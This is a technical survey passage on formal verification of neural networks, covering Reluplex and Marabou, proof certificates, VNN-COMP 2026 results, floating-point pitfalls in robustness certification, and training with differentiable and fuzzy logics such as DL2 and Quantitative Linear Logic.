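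Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and that some decisions are locally robust. Many of the ReLUs never had to be split into cases.

### What Marabou 2.0 changed

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that uses DeepSoI by default instead. DeepSoI adds up how far each ReLU's input and output are from satisfying the ReLU function, and tries to reduce this sum to 0, which would give a solution. Marabou also uses the sum to choose which ReLU to split on next, picking the one that affects it most.

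Splits now also take less computation, because Marabou gives each piecewise linear constraint extra variables so that a split only has to change a bound. For a ReLU, one can use the variable a = h − z, which is never negative. The active case is then a ≤ 0 and the inactive case is h ≤ 0. Marabou therefore never has to add an equation during the search, which would require rebuilding its whole table of equations. Wu and colleagues report that this cut the running time of the simplex part by more than half.

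The third change is that Marabou computes linear bounds on all the neurons from the current limits each time the search reaches a new state. If a ReLU can only be active, or only inactive, within these bounds, Marabou does not need to split on it. Marabou can also tighten the bounds and then pass the whole problem to the MILP solver Gurobi, because the two solvers tend to do well on different problems.

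### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers now rely mainly on bounds and split only when the bounds are inconclusive. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) uses the common term "stable" for a neuron whose total cannot cross 0 within its computed interval. A stable ReLU is linear, so only unstable ones need splitting. Like the MILP search described earlier, a branch-and-bound verifier splits an unstable ReLU wherever the lower bound on the output is still below 1/2.

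This works only if the bounds use the constraints that the splits add. At ε = 1/5, plain intervals give y ≥ 0.2, because h1 and h2 can each be as high as 0.4. The intervals still allow h1 = h2 = 0.4 when both ReLUs are fixed as active, so splitting ReLUs with plain intervals would never certify the decision. When the first ReLU is active, the verifier has to add the constraint x1 ≥ x2, which forces h2 to 0 and raises the bound to 0.6.

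*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several verifiers of this kind. α,β-CROWN builds the split conditions into its linear bounds, which it computes on a graphics processor. NeuralSAT learns from contradictions which combinations of splits to rule out, as general SMT solvers do. The example network needs neither technique, because the triangle relaxation already gives its exact minimum on every box.

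### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample can be confirmed by running the network on it, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" can't be checked this way, and it comes from a large program that usually calculates with rounded numbers. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) addresses this by having the verifier record a proof as it searches.

The proof is a tree with the same shape as the search, branching at every split. Every leaf holds multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, as in Farkas's lemma. The tree may also contain lemmas, which are bounds that the verifier derived from a ReLU. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) explains that the verifier gets the multipliers from two vectors it keeps for each variable, one for the upper bound and one for the lower bound, which it updates whenever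 it tightens a bound.

For the example network at ε = 1/5, with y ≤ 1/2 as the negated property, a complete certificate fits into a small table:

| | First ReLU active | First ReLU inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | h2 ≤ 0, because z2 = −z1 ≤ 0 | h2 ≤ 0.4, because z2 = x2 − x1 ≤ 0.4 |
| Combined equation | y − 1 + x1 − x2 + h2 = 0 | y − 1 + h1 + h2 = 0 |
| Highest value of the left side | 0.5 − 1 + 0.7 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 1 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.1 |

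In both cases the left side is always negative, so it cannot equal 0.

An independent checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query. It then visits every node and checks that the split covers both states of the ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. None of this requires a search, so the checker can be much simpler than the verifier. It could still contain errors, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker written in Imandra, a system for proving theorems about programs, with a formal proof that its core check is sound.

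Proofs can be very large because they grow with the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary parts makes proofs 37–82% smaller. Marabou's proof mode works with only some of the tool's features, and in the 2024 version it could not run in parallel. A certificate covers only the query as stated, so the checker would accept a correct proof even if someone had entered the wrong ε or the wrong network.

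### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020, tests verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026. Marabou, which came second in 2023, did not take part. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The table shows the top five tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting. The last column also counts cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

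| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. NeuralSAT would have scored higher without its wrong answers, 86 of which came from one benchmark on classifying sentences.

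Exact verification has become much faster since 2017. Some of the original ACAS Xu problems took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The next table lists some of the other benchmarks. Where Ladner and colleagues report only a total time for a benchmark, the limit shown is an average.

| Benchmark | Network size | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
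|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Networks with certified training | seven-layer convolutional networks | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |

Size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN easily handled the largest network in the table, partly because some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The small vision transformers were much harder because they contain operations other than ReLU and their proposers had removed the easy cases. The problems selected for the networks with certified training were also mostly difficult. On the full test sets for those networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

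Some of the "proved" answers in these figures may not be proofs. The correct answer is usually unknown, so a tool that reports "unsatisfiable" loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox's developers say that the "unsatisfiable" results from their tool, another entrant, are unsound because it estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation. The competition still counted 204 of them as solved. On the vision transformers, ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while no other tool proved more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks, but this does not establish that the other 77 properties hold. Requiring checkable proofs would settle such cases, and the organisers name this as a long-term goal.

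### Comparison with the Łukasiewicz route

A network query and a robustness entailment describe the same piecewise linear problem, and both are passed to an SMT or MILP solver. They differ in how the problem is written and in what the solver can do with it.

| | Network query | Łukasiewicz entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and ε | ordinary numbers | variables that side formulas fix at fractions |
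| Hidden values above 1 | allowed | rescaled or split into several neurons |
| Case distinctions per copy of the example network | 2 | 3 or 4, depending on the formula |
| Bounds before and during the search | computed layer by layer from the network | only the solver's general-purpose methods |

The first three differences come from the logic's language and would disappear if a preprocessor turned the side formulas back into neurons with ordinary numerical weights.

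The last difference probably matters most for speed. A general Łukasiewicz solver receives formulas with no indication of which variables belong to which layer. Marabou can recover the layers from a list of constraints and then compute bounds on each neuron, and a Łukasiewicz solver could in principle do the same.

VNN-COMP 2026 gives no direct timing comparison, because no Łukasiewicz solver entered and its benchmarks included neither the XOR network nor the rain network. One similar benchmark consists of 32 networks with two inputs that compute maxima and minima of linear functions, the same form as the lattice representation. These networks have between 8 and 64 linear functions, compared with 48 regions for the rain network. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT all solved every problem, taking at most about ten minutes per problem, whereas the robustness checks on the rain network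 took up to two months. The rain checks were harder in some ways, with four inputs and two copies of the network, and they ran on different hardware. Still, these results suggest that nested maxima and minima don't by themselves make a problem slow to solve.

The translation also works in the other direction. Since every Łukasiewicz formula describes a network, a network verifier can check whether the formula's value can fall below 1. A VNN-COMP benchmark similarly turns 100 random formulas of ordinary logic, with up to 100 variables, into ReLU networks. A second output rejects any input that is not exactly 0 or 1, as the premise X ∨ ¬X does in Łukasiewicz logic. Four tools solved all 100 problems. Using such tools as Łukasiewicz provers would add the bound tightening that existing Łukasiewicz solvers lack, although a tool that rounds could have trouble with premises such as Z ↔ ¬Z, which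 hold at a single point.

### Global robustness with two copies

Marabou accepts queries over several networks, so a user can state global robustness by entering the same network twice. The 2024 method by Athavale and colleagues uses Marabou in this way. For the example network with the threshold at 3/4, the query asks for inputs x and x′ with

- −ε ≤ xᵢ′ − xᵢ ≤ ε for each coordinate
- y ≥ 3/4 for the first copy
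- y′ < 1/2 for the second copy

Here, closeness takes two linear inequalities per input, with no variable Pᵢ and no disjunction. As with IBP, the difficulty is that x can be anywhere in the square. All four ReLUs are unstable, which gives 16 activation patterns.

A condition on one copy of the network can tighten the bounds on the other, and here the tighter bounds solve the problem without splitting. Since h1 is at least z1 and h2 is at least 0, the condition 1 − h1 − h2 ≥ 3/4 implies z1 ≤ 1/4. By the same argument z2 ≤ 1/4, so the original inputs differ by at most 1/4. The closeness constraints then limit the difference between the changed inputs to 1/4 + 2ε. A verifier can find this bound by using a linear program to maximize each total in the second copy. With the tighter bounds, the triangle relaxation gives y′ ≥ 3/4 − 2ε, which is the exact minimum and certifies the network up to ε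 = 1/8. Larger networks will usually need splits as well.

Competition entrants could not state such properties directly until 2026, when version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard format for queries, began to allow several runs of a network. Two new benchmarks based on ACAS Xu exist only in this version. On the "isomorphic" benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems and PyRAT solved 40. On the "monotonic" benchmark, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Neither benchmark tests global robustness, so the results give only a rough idea of what is now feasible with two runs of a network.

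### Exact proofs and rounded programs

Most verifiers assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers run it in floating point, which rounds after every operation. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs it.

The example network shows this if it gains a third hidden neuron that always outputs 1,000,000 and its output bias is reduced by the same amount, from 1 to −999,999. The exact function is unchanged. At (0.8, 0.2) its output is 0.4, and the decision stays negative under every input change of less than 0.05. But in 32-bit floating point, numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart. At (0.76, 0.24), a program that starts with 1,000,000 and subtracts h1 = 0.52 rounds the result from 999,999.48 to 999,999.5. Adding the bias gives 0.5, a positive decision, although the exact output is 0.48. The input has changed by only 0.04,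 so the exact certificate is wrong for this program.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this can happen with realistic networks. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions and a limit on the network's slope, and measures input changes by Euclidean distance. For each of three image classifiers, he found 30 false certificates, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual bounds on input changes, his search found none among the test images.

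He then altered the weights in much the same way as above, adding a large constant in the last hidden layer and cancelling it at the output. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the program labelled differently. On CIFAR-10, the same attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher, because the search may have missed some. Someone submitting a network for certification could therefore prepare it so that some of its certificates are false.

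Murray notes that rounding also causes false certificates from complete verifiers. A proof checker with exact arithmetic doesn't prevent them, because it removes rounding errors from the proof but not from the network. The competition has a related problem with counterexamples near the boundary. In 2026, the organisers ran every reported counterexample in a fixed software environment. If the network's output missed the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool received full points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

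The logical approach has the same weakness. A formula in Łukasiewicz logic represents the exact function, so a proof of the entailment applies only to the exact network, even if the translation and the solver make no rounding errors.

For every method, the remedy is the same kind of error margin as for rounded weights and fitted functions. Here η is the most by which the program's output can differ from the exact output. In the altered example network, η is about 1/32, so the exact output has to stay below 1/2 − 1/32. This reduces the certified bound at (0.8, 0.2) from just under 0.05 to about 0.034. The hard part is finding an η that holds for every input within the bound. Murray's own certifier computes one from the weights and rejects every certificate that he had refuted. This excluded few images on most of his networks, but it excluded more on CIFAR-10 until he used more precise measurements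 of the network to reduce η.

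## Training networks with fuzzy-logic robustness formulas

The methods so far all start from a trained network, but many-valued logic can also be used during training. The truth value of a robustness formula changes gradually as the network's weights change, so training can raise it in small steps, just as it reduces the network's errors on examples. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning formulas into numbers that training can improve. Training on such a number often makes a network more robust, but a high truth value does not prove that the network is robust.

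### Turning a formula into a loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. With a differentiable logic, the loss has two parts:

λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · (logical loss)

The prediction loss measures errors on labelled examples, and the logical loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the formula. The balance between the two losses, λ, is hard to choose by hand, and a poor choice can put one logic at a disadvantage. In *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) therefore let an algorithm adjust λ during training.

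Marc Fischer and colleagues designed the best-known differentiable logic, DL2, for this purpose in 2019. In DL2, 0 means true and a positive number is a penalty. The other candidates are fuzzy logics, such as Łukasiewicz, Gödel and product logic. Their truth values run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so the loss is 1 minus the truth value.

| | DL2 | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
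| a and b | a + b | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) | ab |
| a or b | ab | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) | a + b − ab |
| a implies b | no separate rule | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b/a |

Logicians call the last entry the Goguen implication. DL2 translates the comparison a ≤ b as max(0, a − b). It has no operation for "not" and instead rewrites "not (a ≤ b)" as b < a.

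### The losses and gradients on the example network

In the previous section, Reluplex found the adversarial example (0.8, 0.2). The example network outputs 0.4 at this point, but a positive decision requires at least 0.5. In the fuzzy logics, this requirement is the formula 1/2 → φ.

| Logic | Truth value | Loss | Change in loss if the output rises by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | – | 0.1 | −0.01 |
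| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.01 |
| Product (Goguen) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.02 |

Training uses only the slope, or gradient, in the last column, so the much larger Gödel loss makes no difference here. The Gödel truth value jumps from 0.5 to 1 when the output reaches 0.5, but the gradient does not reflect this jump. DL2 and Łukasiewicz logic have the same loss for any single comparison of numbers between 0 and 1.

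Suppose training takes one step of size 0.1 and changes only the output neuron. With DL2, Łukasiewicz or Gödel logic, the bias rises from 1 to 1.1 and the weight on the active hidden neuron rises from −1 to −0.94. The output at (0.8, 0.2) is then 0.536, and the decision is positive. The Goguen implication doubles both changes, which gives an output of 0.672.

The logics differ more when the network's outputs appear on both sides of an implication. Suppose the formula is φₖ → φⱼ and class j should have the higher output, but its output is 0.4 and class k's is 0.6. The Łukasiewicz gradient raises j's output and lowers k's at equal rates. The Gödel gradient only raises j's. The Goguen gradient raises j's at a rate of 1.67 and lowers k's at a rate of 1.11.

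Conjunctions cause more trouble. A classifier with ten classes needs nine comparisons to hold at once. If each has the truth value 0.8, their Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0 and its gradient is also 0, so training has no direction in which to improve the network. In Gödel logic, the gradient is nonzero only for the lowest of the nine values. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) reports that training with Gödel logic can stall in shallow local minima, where no small change improves the result. The product of the nine values is 0.13, and its gradient is nonzero for all nine comparisons, but each slope is only 0.17. In DL2, every violated comparison has slope 1.

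Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas call a conjunction shadow-lifting if improving either part always improves the whole. DL2 and product logic are shadow-lifting, but Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic aren't. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no conjunction can be shadow-lifting, associative and idempotent at once, where idempotent means that "φ and φ" has the same value as φ.

One way to measure how far a fuzzy logic departs from classical logic is to average the truth values of classical laws over all inputs. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2025), in a poster also titled *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning with Logical Constraints*, did this for ten laws and got 0.93 for Łukasiewicz logic but only 0.60 for Gödel logic. The Gödel score is low because they define the implication a → b to be 1 only if a is strictly below b. With the usual definition, which also gives 1 when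 a and b are equal, eight of the ten laws have the value 1 everywhere and the average is 0.95.

### Why a high truth value is not a certificate

No training run can evaluate a robustness formula at every permitted input, so DL2 replaces "for every input" with the worst input a search finds. The usual search, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box of permitted inputs and takes small steps that increase the logical loss. If a step leaves the box, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. Training then lowers the loss at the point where the search ended. A truth value of 1 therefore means only that the search found no violation.

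The search can easily fail, even on the example network. With ε = 3/10 around (1/2, 1/2), the decision is wrong only in two corners of the box, which together make up 1/36 of its area. Everywhere else, the DL2 loss is 0 and the three fuzzy truth values are 1, so the gradient is 0 and a search that starts there never moves. There is a 43% chance that thirty random starts all miss the corners, and training then records a perfect score for a decision that is not robust.

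A better loss for the search is 1/2 − f, which continues below 0 when the output is above 1/2 instead of stopping at 0. Following its slope from any starting point with x1 ≠ x2 leads to one of the two corners, which finds the violation here. On larger networks, the search can still get stuck without finding a violation.

A truth value close to 1 does not guarantee a correct decision. For example, the Łukasiewicz value at (0.8, 0.2) is 0.9, but the decision is wrong. The training loss is also an average over many data points, so it can be low even when the network fails at some of them.

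### One specification for training and verification

Since training gives no certificate, a verifier has to check the finished network. Verification works best if the network was trained for the same property. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a network whose output changes little from one whose label stays the same, and notes that training for one kind of robustness does not necessarily produce another. The Vehicle tutorial *Property-Driven Training* likewise identifies the property being optimised as the main limitation of adversarial training.

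Vehicle is a language for writing such properties once and compiling them for different tools. For the example network, a user would write that f(x′) ≥ 1/2 for every x′ within ε of x. For verification, Vehicle compiles this property into a query like the one in the previous section. For training, it compiles the property into a search over the box for the highest logical loss, which is defined by a differentiable logic. Changing ε in the property updates both the query and the search.

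The training half took longer to develop, and in 2025 Flinkow and colleagues wrote that Vehicle's algorithm for producing training objectives was not yet final. In the 2026 experiments described below, Vehicle passes the properties to Marabou, while a separate program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, does the training. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) had already provided a common language for stating and comparing the rules of DL2, the fuzzy logics and others.

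### What the Maynooth experiments found

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan of Maynooth University made their first comparison in 2023. They applied the constraints only to the training data, which contained few violations, so the constraints had little effect. Later experiments used PGD to find violations, and the results under attack improved sharply. In one experiment, they trained networks on MNIST digits to keep every output from changing by more than 0.05 when the pixels changed by up to 0.3. Under attack, this held for 0.49% of the test images after ordinary training, 92.38% after training with DL2 and 92.18% after training with fuzzy logic. Accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96% with DL2 and to 86.27% with fuzzy logic.

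Verification gave much lower figures. For the 2025 poster, Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks to keep the correct class's output above a threshold at ε = 0.4, then ran the verifier Marabou on 500 test images with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

| Training | Survived attack | Verified at ε = 0.2 | Verified at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.68% | 3 of 444 | 0 of 500 |
| DL2 | 100% | 384 of 413 | 73 of 356 |
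| Fuzzy logic | 100% | 368 of 397 | 27 of 293 |

The totals below 500 apparently leave out the images for which Marabou ran out of time. If those images count as failures, DL2 training led to certificates for 77% of the images at ε = 0.2 and 15% at ε = 0.4. Fuzzy logic has only one row because the property is a single comparison, and the group translates comparisons the same way for all fuzzy logics. The choice among them matters only when a formula has connectives.

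The next experiment used photographs of dice. The network predicts which faces are visible, and the constraint forbids it to predict two opposite faces at once. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, in *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, report these results for 69 test images at ε = 16/255:

| Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Verified by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0 of 66 |
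| DL2 | 91.3% | 37.7% | 0 of 49 |
| Gödel | 91.3% | 7.3% | 0 of 65 |
| Reichenbach | 92.8% | 7.3% | 0 of 65 |
| New smooth logic | 91.3% | 100% | 66 of 66 |

Reichenbach logic uses the product for "and" and 1 − a + ab for "a implies b". The last row is the group's own design. Where DL2 uses max(0, a − b), it uses a version of softplus, the function log(1 + eᶻ), which is close to ReLU but never flat. It also replaces DL2's "and" and "or" with smooth approximations of the maximum and minimum.

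At (1/2, 1/2) the example network outputs 1, so the requirement holds with 0.5 to spare and the DL2 gradient is 0. The gradient of softplus(1/2 − f) with respect to the output still has magnitude 0.38. The search for violations can therefore continue from points where the constraint holds, and training keeps pushing the output further from the threshold.

The advantage remained in a later version of the experiment, although it came with lower accuracy. *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) reports that Marabou verified 91.2% of the images at ε = 16/255 with the new logic, compared with 1.5% for DL2. At ε = 4/255, the figures were 100% and 51.5%. Accuracy was 78.9% with the new logic, compared with 82.6% for DL2 and 85.8% for ordinary training. The dice experiments changed the comparison and the connectives together, so they can't show which change mattered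 more.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, turned similar ideas into a logic with a theory behind it. Fuzzy logics have well-understood algebra and proof systems, but their gradients often vanish. DL2 has useful gradients while a constraint fails but none once it holds, and it has no built-in implication. Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted for training, keeps its gradients, but its conjunction is not associative, so the value of "φ and ψ and χ" can depend on how the parts are grouped.

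In Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), values range from −∞ to ∞. Lower values are truer, and a formula is satisfied when its value is at most 0. The requirement a ≥ b has the value b − a, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For the example network, the value is 0.1 at (0.8, 0.2) and −0.5 at (1/2, 1/2).

Like Łukasiewicz logic, QLL has two conjunctions. One adds the values. The other, which training uses, is a smooth maximum, and the matching disjunction is a smooth minimum:

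- a and b: (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)
- a or b: −(1/p) · log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ)

The number p controls how closely the operators follow the true maximum and minimum. With p = 5, two conditions with the values 0.1 and −0.5 have a conjunction of 0.11. About 95% of the gradient goes to the violated condition (0.1) and 5% to the other. Both conditions therefore always influence training, but the worse one dominates. Conjunction is no longer idempotent, since "φ and φ" exceeds φ by (log 2)/p, which is 0.14 when p = 5.

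The main theorem is a soundness theorem for the limit in which p is infinite and the connectives are the exact maximum and minimum. It states that a formula is true in the ordinary sense exactly when its value is at most 0. Training uses finite p, where this can fail. For example, if two alternatives each have the value 0.1, neither holds, but with p = 5 their disjunction has the value −0.04 and counts as satisfied. A conjunction of comparisons can't be wrongly counted as satisfied in this way, because the smooth maximum is never below the exact one. The theorem also applies to only one input at a time, so it doesn't show that a formula true at the worst input found is true at all inputs.

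Flinkow and colleagues trained small convolutional networks five times for each setting and verified part of the test set with Marabou, again allowing 30 seconds per query. The table shows the average percentage of inputs verified, using p = 5 for QLL and the corresponding setting for STL. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags.

| Property | Ordinary | DL2 | Łukasiewicz | STL | QLL |
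|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1: correct class stays above a threshold | 2.0 | 24.2 | – | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2: correct class stays highest | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1: no footwear class overtakes a clothing item's class, or vice versa | 19.0 | 31.0 | – | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Dice, ε = 4/255: never both of two opposite faces | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 73.5 | 69.7 |
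| Dice, ε = 4/255: exactly one of each opposite pair | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

The first row helps explain the success of the new dice logic. The property is a single comparison, without "and" or "or", so STL and QLL have the same loss. Their loss differs from DL2's only in that it continues below 0 when the property holds. This difference alone raised the verified share from 24.2% to 93.4%. The connectives matter in the second and third rows, where QLL does far better than STL.

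Flinkow and colleagues claim that QLL has substantially higher verified rates than every competitor on every constraint they tested, but in the table STL ties with QLL in the first row and is slightly ahead in the fourth. The results also vary widely between training runs. The 46.0% in the second row has a standard deviation of 23.2 points, and the difference between STL and QLL in the last row is well within the variation.

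The same experiments show that a weak search can make networks look far more robust than they are. In the setting of the second row, 92.3% of the test images survived an attack on the Łukasiewicz-trained networks that used the Łukasiewicz loss, but only 0.2% survived when the attack used the QLL loss. For Gödel logic, the figures were 94.7% and 0.3%. Marabou ran out of time on less than 1% of the images for these networks, so it found real counterexamples for nearly all the images. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel losses therefore failed both to make the networks robust and to reveal that they weren't.

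### When training makes certification easier

Training on a formula helps most if the loss still has a useful gradient once the formula holds. Training with a larger ε than the certificate needs also helps. In the 2025 MNIST experiment, networks trained at ε = 0.4 did much better when verified at ε = 0.2. With QLL, the share of digits for which the correct class provably stays highest rose from 46.0% to 88.2%.

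Training can also make verification harder. Marabou left 3 of the 69 dice images unresolved after ordinary training, but 20 after DL2 training. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, it resolved all 500 images for the ordinary network but left 144 unresolved for the DL2 network. DL2 training probably brought the largest change that the network tolerates closer to the ε being tested, and cases near that limit are the hardest to decide.

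Training on interval bounds gives much stronger results for plain local robustness. IBP-trained MNIST networks reached 93.80% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3, while QLL training led to 46.0% at ε = 0.2. The comparison is rough, because the QLL networks were deliberately small and the verifier had only 30 seconds per query. Differentiable logics are mainly attractive because they can also be used to train for other properties, such as the dice constraint. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow and colleagues used DL2 to train a gliding drone's controller to pitch the drone up when it is just above its intended path and pitching down fast. The share of test cases that satisfied this rule under attack rose from 0% to 95.31%, but the average prediction error more than tripled.

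The two approaches can be combined, and the Maynooth group names certified training as a next step. Training would compute a lower bound on the formula's truth value over the whole box and raise that bound, instead of searching for the worst input. For the example network with ε = 0.1 around (1/2, 1/2), IBP bounds the output between 0.6 and 1, which certifies that 1/2 → φ has the value 1 throughout the box. With ε = 0.2, the lower bound on the truth value is only 0.7, although the decision is robust. Training could change the weights to raise this bound, and the network would be certified once the bound reached 1.
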